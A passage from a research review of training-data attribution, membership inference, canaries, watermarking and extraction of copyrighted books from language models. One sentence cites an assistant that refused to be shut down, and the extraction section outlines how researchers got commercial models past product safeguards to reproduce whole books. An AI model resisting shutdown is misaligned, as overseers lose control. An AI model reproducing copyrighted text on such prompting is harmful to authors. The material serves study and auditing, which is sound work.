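The effects of removing single documents don't add up to the effect of removing them as a group. If a chatbot needs only five of forty copies of a flood report to quote it, removing any one copy changes nothing, so each has an influence of zero, yet removing all forty changes the answer. The same can happen with different documents that contain the same fact. For example, a council notice, a weather bulletin and a resident's blog might each be enough for the model to learn that a culvert collapsed.

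Dai and Gifford point out that removing duplicates from a corpus could therefore make outputs easier to trace. They tested removing only one image, person or artist at a time, so their figures are not evidence that training images don't matter, and they acknowledge that attribution to larger groups may still work. They also note that large commercial image generators have reproduced near-identical training images in about one output per million. Such an output could still depend heavily on one image.

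Since repetition is a property of the data, they expect the same decay in other kinds of model. The deletion experiment by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues gives some evidence for this in text, because near-duplicates often made up for the missing copies. Removing one page from a large corpus probably changes nothing for a common phrase or a famous fact.

Text also contains many details that a model can't infer from other documents. A painting's hills resemble other hills, but reports about other floods don't contain the name of a collapsed culvert. If only the newspaper and two reprints mentioned Harrow Lane, removing all three could leave the model with almost no chance of producing the sentence, however large the rest of the corpus is. Whether an answer changes also depends on how the software picks tokens. With greedy decoding, a small drop in a token's probability often doesn't change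 the output, while random sampling may pick a different word and then continue differently. An ensemble of language models with removable documents could test these points, but the diffusion study did not include one.

### Attribution to groups

If similar documents substitute for one another, removing them together makes sense. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) estimates how an image generator would change if a whole group of images, such as an artistic style or a type of object, were removed from its training data. The direct test is again to retrain the model without each group.

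GUDA instead starts from the finished model and briefly trains it further to unlearn one group of training images. It trains the model to remove noise from that group's images as if they came from one of the remaining groups, and also to keep its original predictions on the images it should retain. GUDA then compares how well the original and altered models account for a generated image. The group whose removal makes the model account for the image least well gets the highest score.

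The team tested GUDA on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs of ten types of object. For comparison, they also trained ten models from scratch, each without one of the types. GUDA agreed with retraining about the most influential type for 72.7% of 2,048 generated images, while guessing would agree for 10%. It took about 2 hours, and retraining took 208. Picking the type that looked most similar to the image agreed 66.2% of the time and took less than a minute. Adding up scores for individual images from a method called DAS reached 71.6% but took 35 hours. That close result weakens Murata and colleagues' argument that one can't simply add individual scores, at least for groups as distinct as aeroplanes and frogs.

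For artistic styles in the image generator Stable Diffusion, GUDA ranked the same style first as retraining did in 45.6% of cases, compared with 33.8% for visual similarity and about 6% expected from random guessing among the 16 styles. Below the top few places, GUDA's rankings matched those from retraining only loosely, with a correlation of about 0.24.

GUDA's results are compatible with attribution decay. In the test with 96 groups, Dai and Gifford divided the digits at random, so every removed digit had close substitutes in the other groups. Murata and colleagues removed all the frogs at once, which left nothing that looked much like a frog. A group's influence therefore depends on how the training data is divided. GUDA also requires groups that don't overlap, which is a problem when a painter worked in two styles. The choice of groups would matter a great deal in any scheme that paid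 artists by measured influence, and in safety research that attributes behaviour to concepts instead of documents.

### Random seeds

Two training runs with different seeds start from different weights and process the documents in a different order, so they produce different models from the same corpus. Part of the difference between a model trained with a document and one trained without it may therefore be due to chance.

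Suppose removing the flood report raises the loss on a sentence by 0.02 on average, while changing the seed moves the loss by about 0.1 in either direction. A researcher could learn almost nothing about the report's effect from one retraining. They would have to average about 200 runs with the report and 200 without it for the estimated effect to be twice its standard error.

Ilyas and Engstrom avoid this problem by fixing the seed, the data order and everything else except the removed examples, so their scores describe one particular model. Such scores are suited to investigating why a particular chatbot gave an answer, provided the developer kept enough records to repeat the training exactly. An average over many seeds describes what the corpus tends to produce, which is more useful for deciding what to include in the next model.

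Rankings can differ greatly between training runs on the same corpus. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers (the rules for updating the weights). The correlation between the rankings was never above 0.09, even where the scores had predicted the results of retraining well within their own run. If the flood report ranks first in one run, it could easily rank near the middle in another.

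Broader patterns were more stable. Across runs, worked arithmetic examples and simple sums were two to three times as common among the most helpful and the most harmful blocks as in the whole corpus. Adding up the scores would hide the worked examples' effect, because the helpful and harmful scores nearly cancelled. When the team removed all the worked examples and continued training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when the team instead removed the same amount of random text. The test problems used the same format as the worked examples, which explains at least part of the difference.

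### Several stages of training

Attribution scores also cover only the stages of training that researchers examine. The assistant that refused to be shut down had gone through pretraining and fine-tuning, but Grosse and colleagues calculated influence on the pretrained model alone. If fine-tuning produced the refusal, the Hal scene may have contributed little to it. Chen and colleagues scored only the fine-tuning examples for their language model. In the Stable Diffusion test, Murata and colleagues removed styles only from the later training, so even the retrained models they used as the standard kept whatever the original model had already learned about those styles.

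A high score for a fine-tuning example therefore shows that the example changed how the model used what it had already learned. In the flood case, an example conversation that trained the chatbot to quote its sources might rank first, while the newspaper's report would not appear in the list because it was in the pretraining data, not the fine-tuning data.

Lee and colleagues trained one model on computer code and another on web text, neither containing any arithmetic, and then gave both the same 800 updates of arithmetic training. The model trained first on code solved 130 of the 200 test problems, and the other solved 26. Influence scores for short stretches of the arithmetic stage predicted the results of retraining almost perfectly, at 0.995 and 0.996. But these scores covered only the documents used in those stretches, so they could not attribute any of the 104-problem difference to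 the earlier training on code.

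## Testing from outside whether a text was used in training

Influence estimates start from documents known to be in the training data. A newspaper that suspects a commercial developer of training on its articles usually doesn't know what was in the data and can only query the finished model. It can still try membership inference, which statistically tests the model's behaviour for signs that a text was used in training. Most versions need the probabilities that the model assigns to the text's tokens. Anyone can compute these for an open-weight model, but many commercial services do not provide them.

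### Scores from a single model

The simplest test computes the model's loss on the text and flags the text as used in training if the loss is below a threshold. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) showed that overfitting is enough to make a model vulnerable to membership inference. An overfitted model predicts its training examples much better than new ones, so a low loss indicates that the text was in the training data.

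Large language models overfit far less, because they are trained on most documents only once or a few times. Their loss also depends on how predictable the text is, so a news report full of local names that was used in training can easily have a higher loss than a page of legal boilerplate that wasn't. Some tests try to correct for this by comparing the loss with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text.

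*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) proposed a score called Min-K%, which ignores the easy tokens:

1. Compute the probability that the model assigns to each token in the text.
2. Keep only the least likely tokens, for example the bottom 20%.
3. Average the logarithms of their probabilities.
4. Flag the text as used if the average is above a threshold.

Min-K% is based on the idea that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words to which the model gives very low probabilities, and that training on the text raises those probabilities. Suppose a ten-token sentence in the flood report includes two tokens from the name Harrow Lane. A model that has not trained on the report gives those two a probability of 0.001 each and the other eight 0.5 each. If training raises the two to 0.05, the loss falls from 1.94 to 1.15, while the Min-K% average rises from −6.9 to −3.0,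 a change five times as large. Real changes from a single training pass are usually much smaller.

*Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that Min-K% tends to flag unused texts made up of common words, because such texts contain few unlikely tokens.

### Results that came from dates and style

The Min-K% paper reported a 7.4% improvement in AUC over the best earlier test on WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia passages introduced in the same paper. AUC is the probability that a test gives a randomly chosen training text a higher score than a randomly chosen text not used in training. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Other teams soon reported AUCs of around 0.8 on WikiMIA and similar collections.

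These collections were flawed because their used and unused texts could be told apart without consulting any model. WikiMIA, for example, takes its used texts from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its unused texts from pages about events after the start of 2023. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tested several ways of separating the two groups by their text alone. One rule flagged a passage as used if every date in it was before 2023. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 52.3% of the used passages, while the best published test caught 43.2%. A classifier based only on which words a passage contained caught 94.7%.

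They beat the published results on all eight collections tested, although sometimes only narrowly. The table shows the share of training texts that each approach detected in five of these collections.

| Collection | False positive rate | Best published test | Test that ignores the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Gutenberg books | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against one later month | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
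| Captioned images from LAION | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| arXiv papers, one month against the next | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

For the third row, Das and colleagues flagged any paper that cited only work from before 2022. Even papers from consecutive months differed. Those from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a tag for a conference with a March deadline.

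Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, ran a similar check on six collections that more than ten papers had used. Their word classifier often had a higher AUC than the membership tests. The membership tests may have been picking up more than dates and style, but nobody can tell from these collections.

Membership inference attacks lose most of their success when the training texts and the unused texts are alike. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested models with 160 million to 12 billion weights and found that the attacks barely beat guessing in most settings. They attribute this to training with few passes through a huge corpus, and to the fuzzy boundary between used and unused text, since an "unused" article may share whole paragraphs with a used one.

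Removing such overlaps can create a new difference between the groups. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *CheckMIABench* that a word classifier reached an AUC of up to 0.86 on some versions of a benchmark that did this. Their own design avoids the problem by using the Pythia models, whose developers shuffled the training data and saved copies of the models during training. Wang and colleagues took the copies from step 97,000 and compared text used before that step with text used after it. The two groups differed only by chance, and word classifiers could not tell them apart. Neither could any of six membership tests, including loss and Min-K%, which had AUCs from 0.487 to 0.513 on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights.

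### Comparing the model with others

All these tests compare the disputed text with other texts. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, keeps the text the same and compares the model with other models:

1. Train many reference models, each on a random half of a large dataset that resembles the target model's. Each text is then in the training data of about half of them.
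2. Compute every reference model's score on the disputed text, such as its loss.
3. Fit one bell curve to the scores from models trained with the text, and another to the scores from models trained without it.
4. Compute the target model's score on the text, and divide the height of the first curve at that score by the height of the second.
5. Flag the text if this ratio is above a threshold.

Suppose the losses on the flood report average 2.0 for models trained with it and 2.2 for models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the target model's loss is 2.0, the ratio is e², so that loss is about 7.4 times as likely if the model trained on the report as if it didn't. A difficult text raises the reference models' losses too, so its difficulty alone no longer makes it look unused. A version of LiRA that needs less computation uses only models trained without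 the text and measures how unusual the target's score would be among them.

Carlini and colleagues also argued that researchers should judge these tests by the share of training texts they correctly identify at a false positive rate of 0.1% or less. A test can have good average accuracy without identifying any text with confidence. By their measure, LiRA was ten times as powerful as earlier attacks.

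LiRA takes a lot of computation because every reference model must be trained. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to find out whether earlier failures on language models were caused by weak tests. Their models had between 10 million and 1 billion weights, and they used 128 reference models for each attack. When models were trained with a single pass through an amount of text suited to their size, LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for the largest model.

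Repetition raised the AUC considerably, from 0.620 to 0.744, when the team trained a 44-million-weight model twice on half the text instead of once on all of it.

Hayes and colleagues also looked at the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked highest for a model with 140 million weights. The model had trained on 713 of them, and the other 287 were false alarms, even though half of all the tested texts were training texts. They could not get the model to reproduce any of the 713 with meaningful probability, so correctly identifying a training text does not show that the model memorized it. For many texts, the verdict also depended on the random seed of the training run.

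Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, argue that LiRA's original evaluation was too favourable to the attacker. They tested LiRA on images and shopping records, not on language models, using 256 reference models. On CIFAR-10, it identified 10.3% of the training images at a false positive rate of 0.1% when the classifier was as overfitted as in the original evaluation. Ordinary measures against overfitting cut this to 2.7% without making the classifier less accurate. When the classifier was also built from a pretrained model, the figure fell to 0.5%.

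Even these figures depend on a threshold set with the target model's own training data, which an outsider doesn't have. Jebreel and colleagues also set the threshold using the reference models instead, aiming for a false positive rate of 0.001%. The actual rate averaged 0.033% for the classifier with measures against overfitting, so an investigator who uses this method may promise an error rate about 30 times too low. If 10% of the tested images were training images, about 91% of the flags were correct. At 1%, only about 67% were correct, and the figure varied widely between target models.

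### What one training pass leaves behind

The most informative experiment on a language model randomized which documents went into training. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an Ai2 model with about a billion weights. They collected 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen by coin toss. Ai2's released model was a nearly perfect comparison because it was trained on the same data in the same order, without the insertions.

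For 4,832 of the pairs, the documents were new to the model and the team inserted one of them once. On average, the inserted document's tokens became about 2.2% more probable relative to its partner's. The effect was clear across the whole group, and the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. But the effect varied so much between documents that it seldom showed whether a particular one had been inserted. With Ai2's model as the reference, the AUC was 0.767, and at a false positive rate of 1% the main test detected 3.8% of the inserted documents. Adjusting for the noise in each document's score raised this to 8.8%.

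No outsider would have such a good reference model. Without one, the AUC was 0.519 for plain loss, 0.527 for Min-K% and 0.566 for the best-performing score the team tried. A model from a second official Ai2 run, trained on the same data in a different order, was almost as good a reference as the exact match, with an AUC of 0.745. Someone who could retrain a model on the developer's data would therefore not need to reproduce the original random seed, but few outsiders have the data.

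The results also depended on the type of document. With a separate threshold for each source, the test caught 52% of short posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, but only 5.5% of arXiv papers. When Banaei and colleagues turned both models into chat assistants using Ai2's full post-training process, 89% of the average effect remained.

### Why a positive test does not prove use

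Banaei and colleagues could measure false positives because they controlled what went into the training data. Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody can do this for a commercial model, because outsiders can't retrain it without the text. A developer could release its training log to show whether the text was used, but it could also forge the log. People who use membership tests as proof therefore measure false positives in other ways, and Zhang and colleagues find a fault in each.

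The most common substitute is a set of articles published after the training cutoff. These differ from the disputed article in date and style, the same flaw that undermined WikiMIA. They also can't be used to measure how often a model trained without the disputed article would have a low loss on it by chance. Suppose half of all such models would have a very low loss on the disputed article, but none would have a low loss on any other unused article. A test on those other articles would find a false positive rate of zero, although the true rate for the disputed article is 50%.

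Comparing articles from just before and just after a model's training cutoff reduces the differences in date and style, but it only works for texts published in that short period. Developers' stated cutoffs are not always accurate, and the developer of a model with an April cutoff may have last copied a newspaper's website the previous year. The training data would then include none of the newspaper's articles from just before the cutoff, even if it included thousands of older ones.

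A third approach compares the published text with unpublished drafts, assuming the author could just as easily have published any of them. Final versions usually differ from drafts in quality and completeness, which could affect the loss. Publication also changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could have called him Leo Osborne. A developer then removes every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from its training data. Because the model still trained on reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia pages about Harry Potter, it would give the real text a lower loss than a version about Leo Osborne, and the test would wrongly indicate that the developer had used the books.

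The OLMo 2 experiment gives a rough idea of the size of these problems. On documents that neither had trained on, the two official runs with different data orders typically differed in log-probability by 0.0075 per token, about a third of the average effect of training on a document once. Chance differences between training runs therefore seem to be a fairly small problem, at least for runs that start from the same weights and use the same data. Related documents are a much larger problem. Inserting thousands of arXiv papers into the training data raised the log-probability of other arXiv papers, which had not been inserted, by 0.042 per token. Inserting a paper itself added only another 0.023. An outsider who saw the combined rise could easily attribute all of it to training on that paper.

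Developers can also train on paraphrases of a text instead of the original. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) found that this weakens the signal that the text was used.

Membership inference is still useful when researchers control the training data and can measure the method's errors properly, or when investigators need to decide which texts to examine more closely. But when only the developer can inspect the training data, a positive result should not be presented as proof that the developer used a text.

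### Testing a whole collection

A publisher can test its whole archive at once if single documents leave too weak a signal. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) found that existing tests on single texts were no better than guessing and proposed combining many such tests. An author who suspects that a developer used her books would compare scores on the published text with scores on similar text that she never released. According to *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025), the individual tests can be weak as long as together they are better than guessing.

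The gain from combining documents can be large. Let d be the average difference between used and unused documents divided by its standard deviation. For a test with a 5% false positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting real use, the number of matched pairs needed is roughly:

n = (2.49 / d)²

In the OLMo 2 experiment, the average difference was 0.0221 and its standard deviation was 0.0309, so d is about 0.72 and n rounds up to 13. When Banaei and colleagues repeatedly drew 13 pairs from their data, 81% of the draws gave a positive result. The test requires more pairs with a weaker reference model. It required 87 with the version of OLMo 2 that Ai2 had published from before this stage of training. A 5% false positive rate is also too high for a serious accusation. By the same formula, lowering it to 0.1% would require about 31 pairs even with the best reference model.

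Testing more documents reduces random noise but doesn't correct a biased comparison, so it can make a wrong result look more certain. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers that they had not inserted into the model's training data with unused posts from Stack Exchange. In more than 99.9% of trials, the test wrongly classified the papers as used, because the model had trained on other arXiv papers.

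Dataset inference therefore needs unused texts from the same distribution as the disputed ones, and the author must have kept them completely private. Most newspapers don't have hundreds of finished but unpublished reports, and their rejected articles may well differ from the published ones. Even a perfect set of unpublished reports would not solve the Harry Potter problem, because other websites have discussed only the published ones. Testing a collection helps overcome the weakness of the signal, but still nobody knows how the model would have behaved without the texts.

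### Choosing a mark at random

An author can avoid this problem by adding a canary, a random string, to a text before publishing it. The rank test then works as follows:

1. Generate 1,000 random strings of the same form, such as nine-digit numbers.
2. Pick one at random, add it to the page and publish the page. Keep the other 999 secret.
3. When a new model comes out, compute its loss on each of the 1,000 strings in the same context.
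4. Sort the strings by loss and find the position of the published one.

If the published string has the lowest loss of the 1,000 candidates, the p-value is 1/1,000, which is the probability of this result if the developer did not use the string. In general, an unused string has one of the k lowest losses among N candidates with a probability of at most k/N.

The proof relies only on the randomness of the author's choice. A model trained without the string contains no information about which of the 1,000 the author picked. It may happen to favor one of them, but the chance that the author picked that one is 1 in 1,000. The test therefore doesn't require retraining the model or knowing what else was in its corpus. It also avoids the Harry Potter problem, provided the string carries no meaning and people don't write about it. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding the string in the page's code,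 where a crawler would collect it but readers would not see it.

A newspaper can combine weaker results from several pages. Suppose it marks ten pages, drawing a separate string for each from its own list, and decides beforehand to count how many of the published strings rank in the top tenth. For an unused page, the chance is 0.1. The probability that at least five of ten unused pages do so is:

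p = Σ C(10, i) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ⁱ, for i from 5 to 10

Here C(10, i) is the number of ways to choose i pages out of ten. The first term, for exactly five pages, is 0.0015, and the whole sum is about 0.0016. The result is almost as strong as ranking first among 1,000, even if none of the ten strings ranked first.

The calculation is only valid if the newspaper follows the rules it set in advance. If it tests 100 models that never used its pages, the chance that at least one ranks the published string first out of 1,000 is about 10%. A court would also need evidence that the newspaper did not pick its "published" string after looking at the ranking. The page shows which string the newspaper published, but not which alternatives it had prepared. Before publication, the newspaper could deposit a signed hash of the full list with a third party and let that party randomly choose which string to publish.

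A p-value of 0.001 also doesn't mean there is a 99.9% chance that the developer used the page, because that chance depends on the base rate too. Even a correct positive result doesn't show where the developer got the string, because it may have come from another website that copied the page.

Another possible test is whether a model outputs the canary in full. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, includes a string of 28 characters drawn from an alphabet of 16. The chance that random text contains it at any given position is about 2 in 10³⁴, so coincidence is not a realistic explanation if a model outputs it. However, the string could have come from the prompt instead of the training data. A model may also have trained on a paraphrase that left the string out, so a model's failure to output it is weak evidence that the developer did not use the material.

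### How strong a mark has to be

The rank test limits false positives however faint the signal is, but it can still miss real use. Copyright traps are canaries that authors plant in their own works, and Meeus and colleagues describe an experiment with artificial sequences of up to 100 tokens. Zhang and colleagues point out that the original proposal for traps did not include a rank test or show how to limit false positives. A newer proposal, *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026), describes canaries that neither readers nor automated scanners should notice, with a controlled false positive rate intended for use in court.

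The OLMo 2 experiment shows how much repeating a text can help detection. Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers several times and measured how many they could detect at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Copies in the training data | Papers detected |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 8 | 79% |

These percentages are rough, because the team had only about 100 pairs for each number of repeated copies. They also come from whole papers, inserted near the end of pretraining and tested against an almost perfect reference model. A short canary on a web page would probably need more copies. When the team scored only the first 16 tokens of long papers, the AUC was 0.587, compared with 0.726 for the first 4,096 tokens. Training on artificial text, which included random tokens, had more than twice the average effect of training on real documents, but its scores were so unstable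 that the AUC was only 0.645. Documents inserted early in this stage of training had lost at least 79% of their peak effect by the end.

Developers often remove duplicated text before training, so they may remove a canary string that an author repeats on many pages. They may also strip out anything hidden in a page's code. An author could put the canary in the visible text, but readers might then copy or discuss it.

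Using a different string on each page avoids the duplication. Suppose training on a page moves its string into the top tenth only 30% of the time, compared with 10% for an unused page. With ten marked pages, the newspaper would expect about three to rank that high, which gives an unconvincing p-value of 0.07. With 100 marked pages, it would expect about 30, and the probability of getting at least that many by chance is roughly 1 in 40 million. A large website can therefore get strong evidence even if each mark is almost useless alone, but this method can't do the same for the author of a single short story.

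### Watermarked text

A watermark spreads the random choice over the wording of the whole text. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and a language model writes or rewrites the text with a slight preference for green words that readers don't notice. Another model trained on enough of this text picks up some of the preference, so the owner can generate text from that model and count the green words. In an example that Zhang and colleagues cite, a passage contains 28 green tokens when about 9 would be expected by chance, which has a probability of 7 in 10¹⁴. That passage came directly from a watermarking program. A model trained on such text would show a much weaker preference, and detecting it would take more output.

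Zhang and colleagues report that this kind of test can detect training on watermarked text with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text is watermarked. Most publishers' work makes up far less than 5% of a pretraining dataset. A newspaper with a million articles of 1,000 tokens each would make up less than 0.02% of the 5.5 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining. The 5% figure is more relevant to small fine-tuning datasets, where a single source can easily make up that much of the text. Many authors would also object to having a language model reword their work. An advantage over a canary is that the test needs only the model's ordinary answers, not its token probabilities.

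### Works already published

Canaries and watermarks work only if the author makes the random choice before the developer collects the text. A novelist whose book came out in 2015 can't mark the copies already in circulation. She can add a canary to a new edition, but a positive result would show only that a developer had used that edition, and would not be evidence about models trained before it came out.

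Some old documents contain random strings by accident. Meeus and colleagues mention tests by Wei and colleagues on hashes that appear in Stack Exchange posts. Such a hash looks like any other random string of the same length, so an investigator can generate alternatives years later and compare the model's loss on them with its loss on the original. An investigator could test a document with a long random serial number in the same way, as long as the number doesn't appear all over the web. Novels and news reports rarely contain such strings. For these works, an investigator can use only one of the three methods that Zhang and colleagues consider sound, which is to get the model to reproduce a long passage of the text.

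## Extracting training text from a model

Extraction means getting a model to output a long stretch of its training text, word for word or nearly so. It can work on published books, without access to the training corpus. In the standard test, described in *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), the investigator takes 100 tokens from a document, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50.

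### Why a long match is strong evidence

A model that never trained on a passage can still guess the next word, but to reproduce the passage it has to guess right every time. Suppose it gives each correct token a probability of 0.3. Every further token then multiplies the chance of a complete match by 0.3:

| Length of the match | Chance of producing it without having seen it |
|---|---|
| 7 tokens (about 5 words) | 1 in 4,600 |
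| 10 tokens | 1 in 170,000 |
| 50 tokens (about 37 words) | about 1 in 10²⁶ |

The calculation is unreliable when the text is easy to predict. If a model gives each token of a standard software licence a probability of 0.9, it will produce a given 50-token stretch about once in 200 attempts, even if it never trained on that particular file.

Quotations cause a different error. Suzanne Collins's novel *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". A model that trained on the poem but not on the novel could reproduce those lines, and a careless investigator would count them as text from the novel.

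The prompt can also supply the text being extracted. One earlier method searched automatically for a prompt that would make a model output a chosen sentence. It counted a success whenever the prompt was shorter than the sentence, and it worked for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues then got the same result from Llama 2 13B with a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. The model couldn't have memorized Brunson's remark, so success with this method is not evidence that it had memorized Gretzky's.

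Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens because false positives are rare at that length. In the Wikipedia test on OLMo 2 32B, about a quarter of the apparent ten-token hits were predictable text. At 50 tokens, the model correctly completed 0.74% of 5,000 training passages and one of 5,000 comparison passages, and that one turned out to have been in the training data. The 50-token minimum is still a convention, since 30 tokens of distinctive prose can be better evidence than 50 tokens of licence text.

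### How many attempts it takes

The standard test checks only the model's single most likely continuation. Probabilistic extraction instead measures how likely the model is to produce a passage at all. Anyone with access to token probabilities can run the passage through the model once and multiply the probabilities of its tokens to get p, the chance of producing it in one attempt. Then:

chance of producing it at least once in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

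For a 50-token passage, the number of attempts changes enormously with the probability per token:

| Probability of each token | p | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.605 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | about 580 |
| 0.5 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | about 3 × 10¹⁵ |

To decide how high p must be to count as evidence of memorization, Cooper and colleagues paired books from Llama 3.1's training data with later books by the same authors. They calculated p for every overlapping 50-token passage in both books, removed quotations of older works from the later book, and set the threshold at the highest p among its remaining passages. For the 70-billion-weight model, the thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. Even the highest threshold corresponds to an average probability of only 0.38 per token.

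| Book | Share of the text above the threshold | Share above a threshold 100,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 31.3% | 28.4% |

The false positive rate of these thresholds is unknown because each comes from a single comparison book, and another book might have contained a more predictable passage. Most of the text stays above a much stricter threshold (last column), which is reassuring.

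Very little of this text would ever appear in an answer. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to extract. At a thousand attempts per second, that is nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore call a passage extractable only if it is above the threshold and the model would almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of attempts. With 100,000 attempts per passage, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable word for word, or 18.7% if up to five tokens may differ. The rest of this text is memorized only in the sense that the model assigns it a far higher probability than comparable text it was not trained on.

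### Whole books

The tests above give the model the correct preceding text for each passage. Recovering a whole book is harder because, after the first lines, the model has to continue from its own output, including any errors. Ahmed and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Cooper and others gave Llama 3.1 70B a short piece of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and the model reproduced the entire book almost word for word.

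That model is open, so the researchers could control how it picked its tokens and did not face a product's safeguards. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models on thirteen books, eleven of them still in copyright in the United States. They supplied only a sentence or two from the start of each book. They counted only passages with at least 100 matching words in the right order. They allowed small gaps between matching stretches but did not count the words in the gaps.

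The best run on each model recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced nearly all of three other books, one in copyright and two in the public domain. Most of the other experiments recovered 10% or less.

The percentages can't be used to rank the models, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each one and mostly reported the best run. A direct request worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, but the researchers needed 258 attempts to get a usable first response from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5,179 to get one from GPT-4.1. They list monetary cost among the limits of their work.

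The researchers had no list of what these models were trained on, so their evidence is the length of the matches. This is still strong evidence, because a model that is given only the first lines of a novel and then produces thousands of its words in order must have learned them from some copy of the text.

### The Whack-a-Mole dispute

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a copyrighted book. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, then tested them on 81 books left out of the fine-tuning. For each excerpt of 300 to 500 words, they gave the model a detailed summary and generated 100 answers.

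The main measure, book memorization coverage, is the percentage of a book's words that appear in at least one answer as part of a run of five or more matching words. Coverage averaged 35.2% when the researchers fine-tuned a model on the same author's other books. It averaged 48.5% on a separate set of books by 32 other authors when they fine-tuned the model only on Haruki Murakami's novels. GPT-4o without fine-tuning averaged 7.4%.

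A. Feder Cooper, who worked on both studies described above, objected in September 2026 that this procedure does not show that the models reproduce most of a book. Five words are too few to rule out coincidence, and pooling 100 answers per excerpt gives coincidences many chances to add up. In the paper's own results, for example, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 38.9% on Sally Rooney's *Normal People*, although the longest verbatim run reported from any single answer was 18 words.

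Cooper's other main objection was to the summaries, each of which was about half as long as the excerpt, named the characters and kept the original order of events. The researchers removed any run of five or more words that an answer shared with its summary, but a model can rebuild a phrase from words that the summary supplied separately. Suppose a novel contains "the sisters walked down to the flooded mill before dawn", and the summary mentions that "before dawn, two sisters walk down to a mill that has flooded". A model that has never seen the novel could easily write "walked down to the flooded mill before dawn", an eight-word match that the filter would leave intact.

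Cooper accepted that the long matches were real. Some of the models' answers contained more than 460 consecutive words from a book, and neither coincidence nor summarizing can explain a match that long.

Liu and colleagues do not mention Cooper's objections in the current version of their paper, but it includes three analyses that bear on them. The first breaks coverage down by the length of the match:

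| Length of the match | Share of covered words, Murakami fine-tuning | Share of covered words, same-author fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |

In the table, at least three-quarters of the covered words come from matches of fewer than ten words. This supports Cooper over Liu and colleagues, who cite the 5.6% of covered words in matches of 50 words or more as evidence that the coverage does not come from short generic matches. With average coverage of 48.5%, those longer matches account for only about 2.7% of a typical book.

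The average hides a few books that the models clearly memorized at length. These are the five highest results for long matches:

| Book and model | Headline coverage | Share of the book in matches of over 50 words |
|---|---|---|
| *Coraline*, GPT-4o | 91.9% | 68.9% |
| *The Hunger Games*, GPT-4o | 79.2% | 43.6% |
| *Twilight*, GPT-4o | 85.9% | 43.6% |
| *Sapiens*, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% | 41.6% |
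| *Sapiens*, GPT-4o | 68.1% | 24.1% |

The second analysis estimates how much coverage arises by chance. Two unrelated books cover 0.9% of each other on average, and answers written for one book cover 11.1% of an unrelated one. Liu and colleagues conclude that their results are far above chance, but 11.1% is almost a third of the average for same-author fine-tuning. It also excludes any leakage from the summaries, because those answers came from summaries of a different book. A better control would apply the whole procedure, including the summaries, to novels published after the models were trained.

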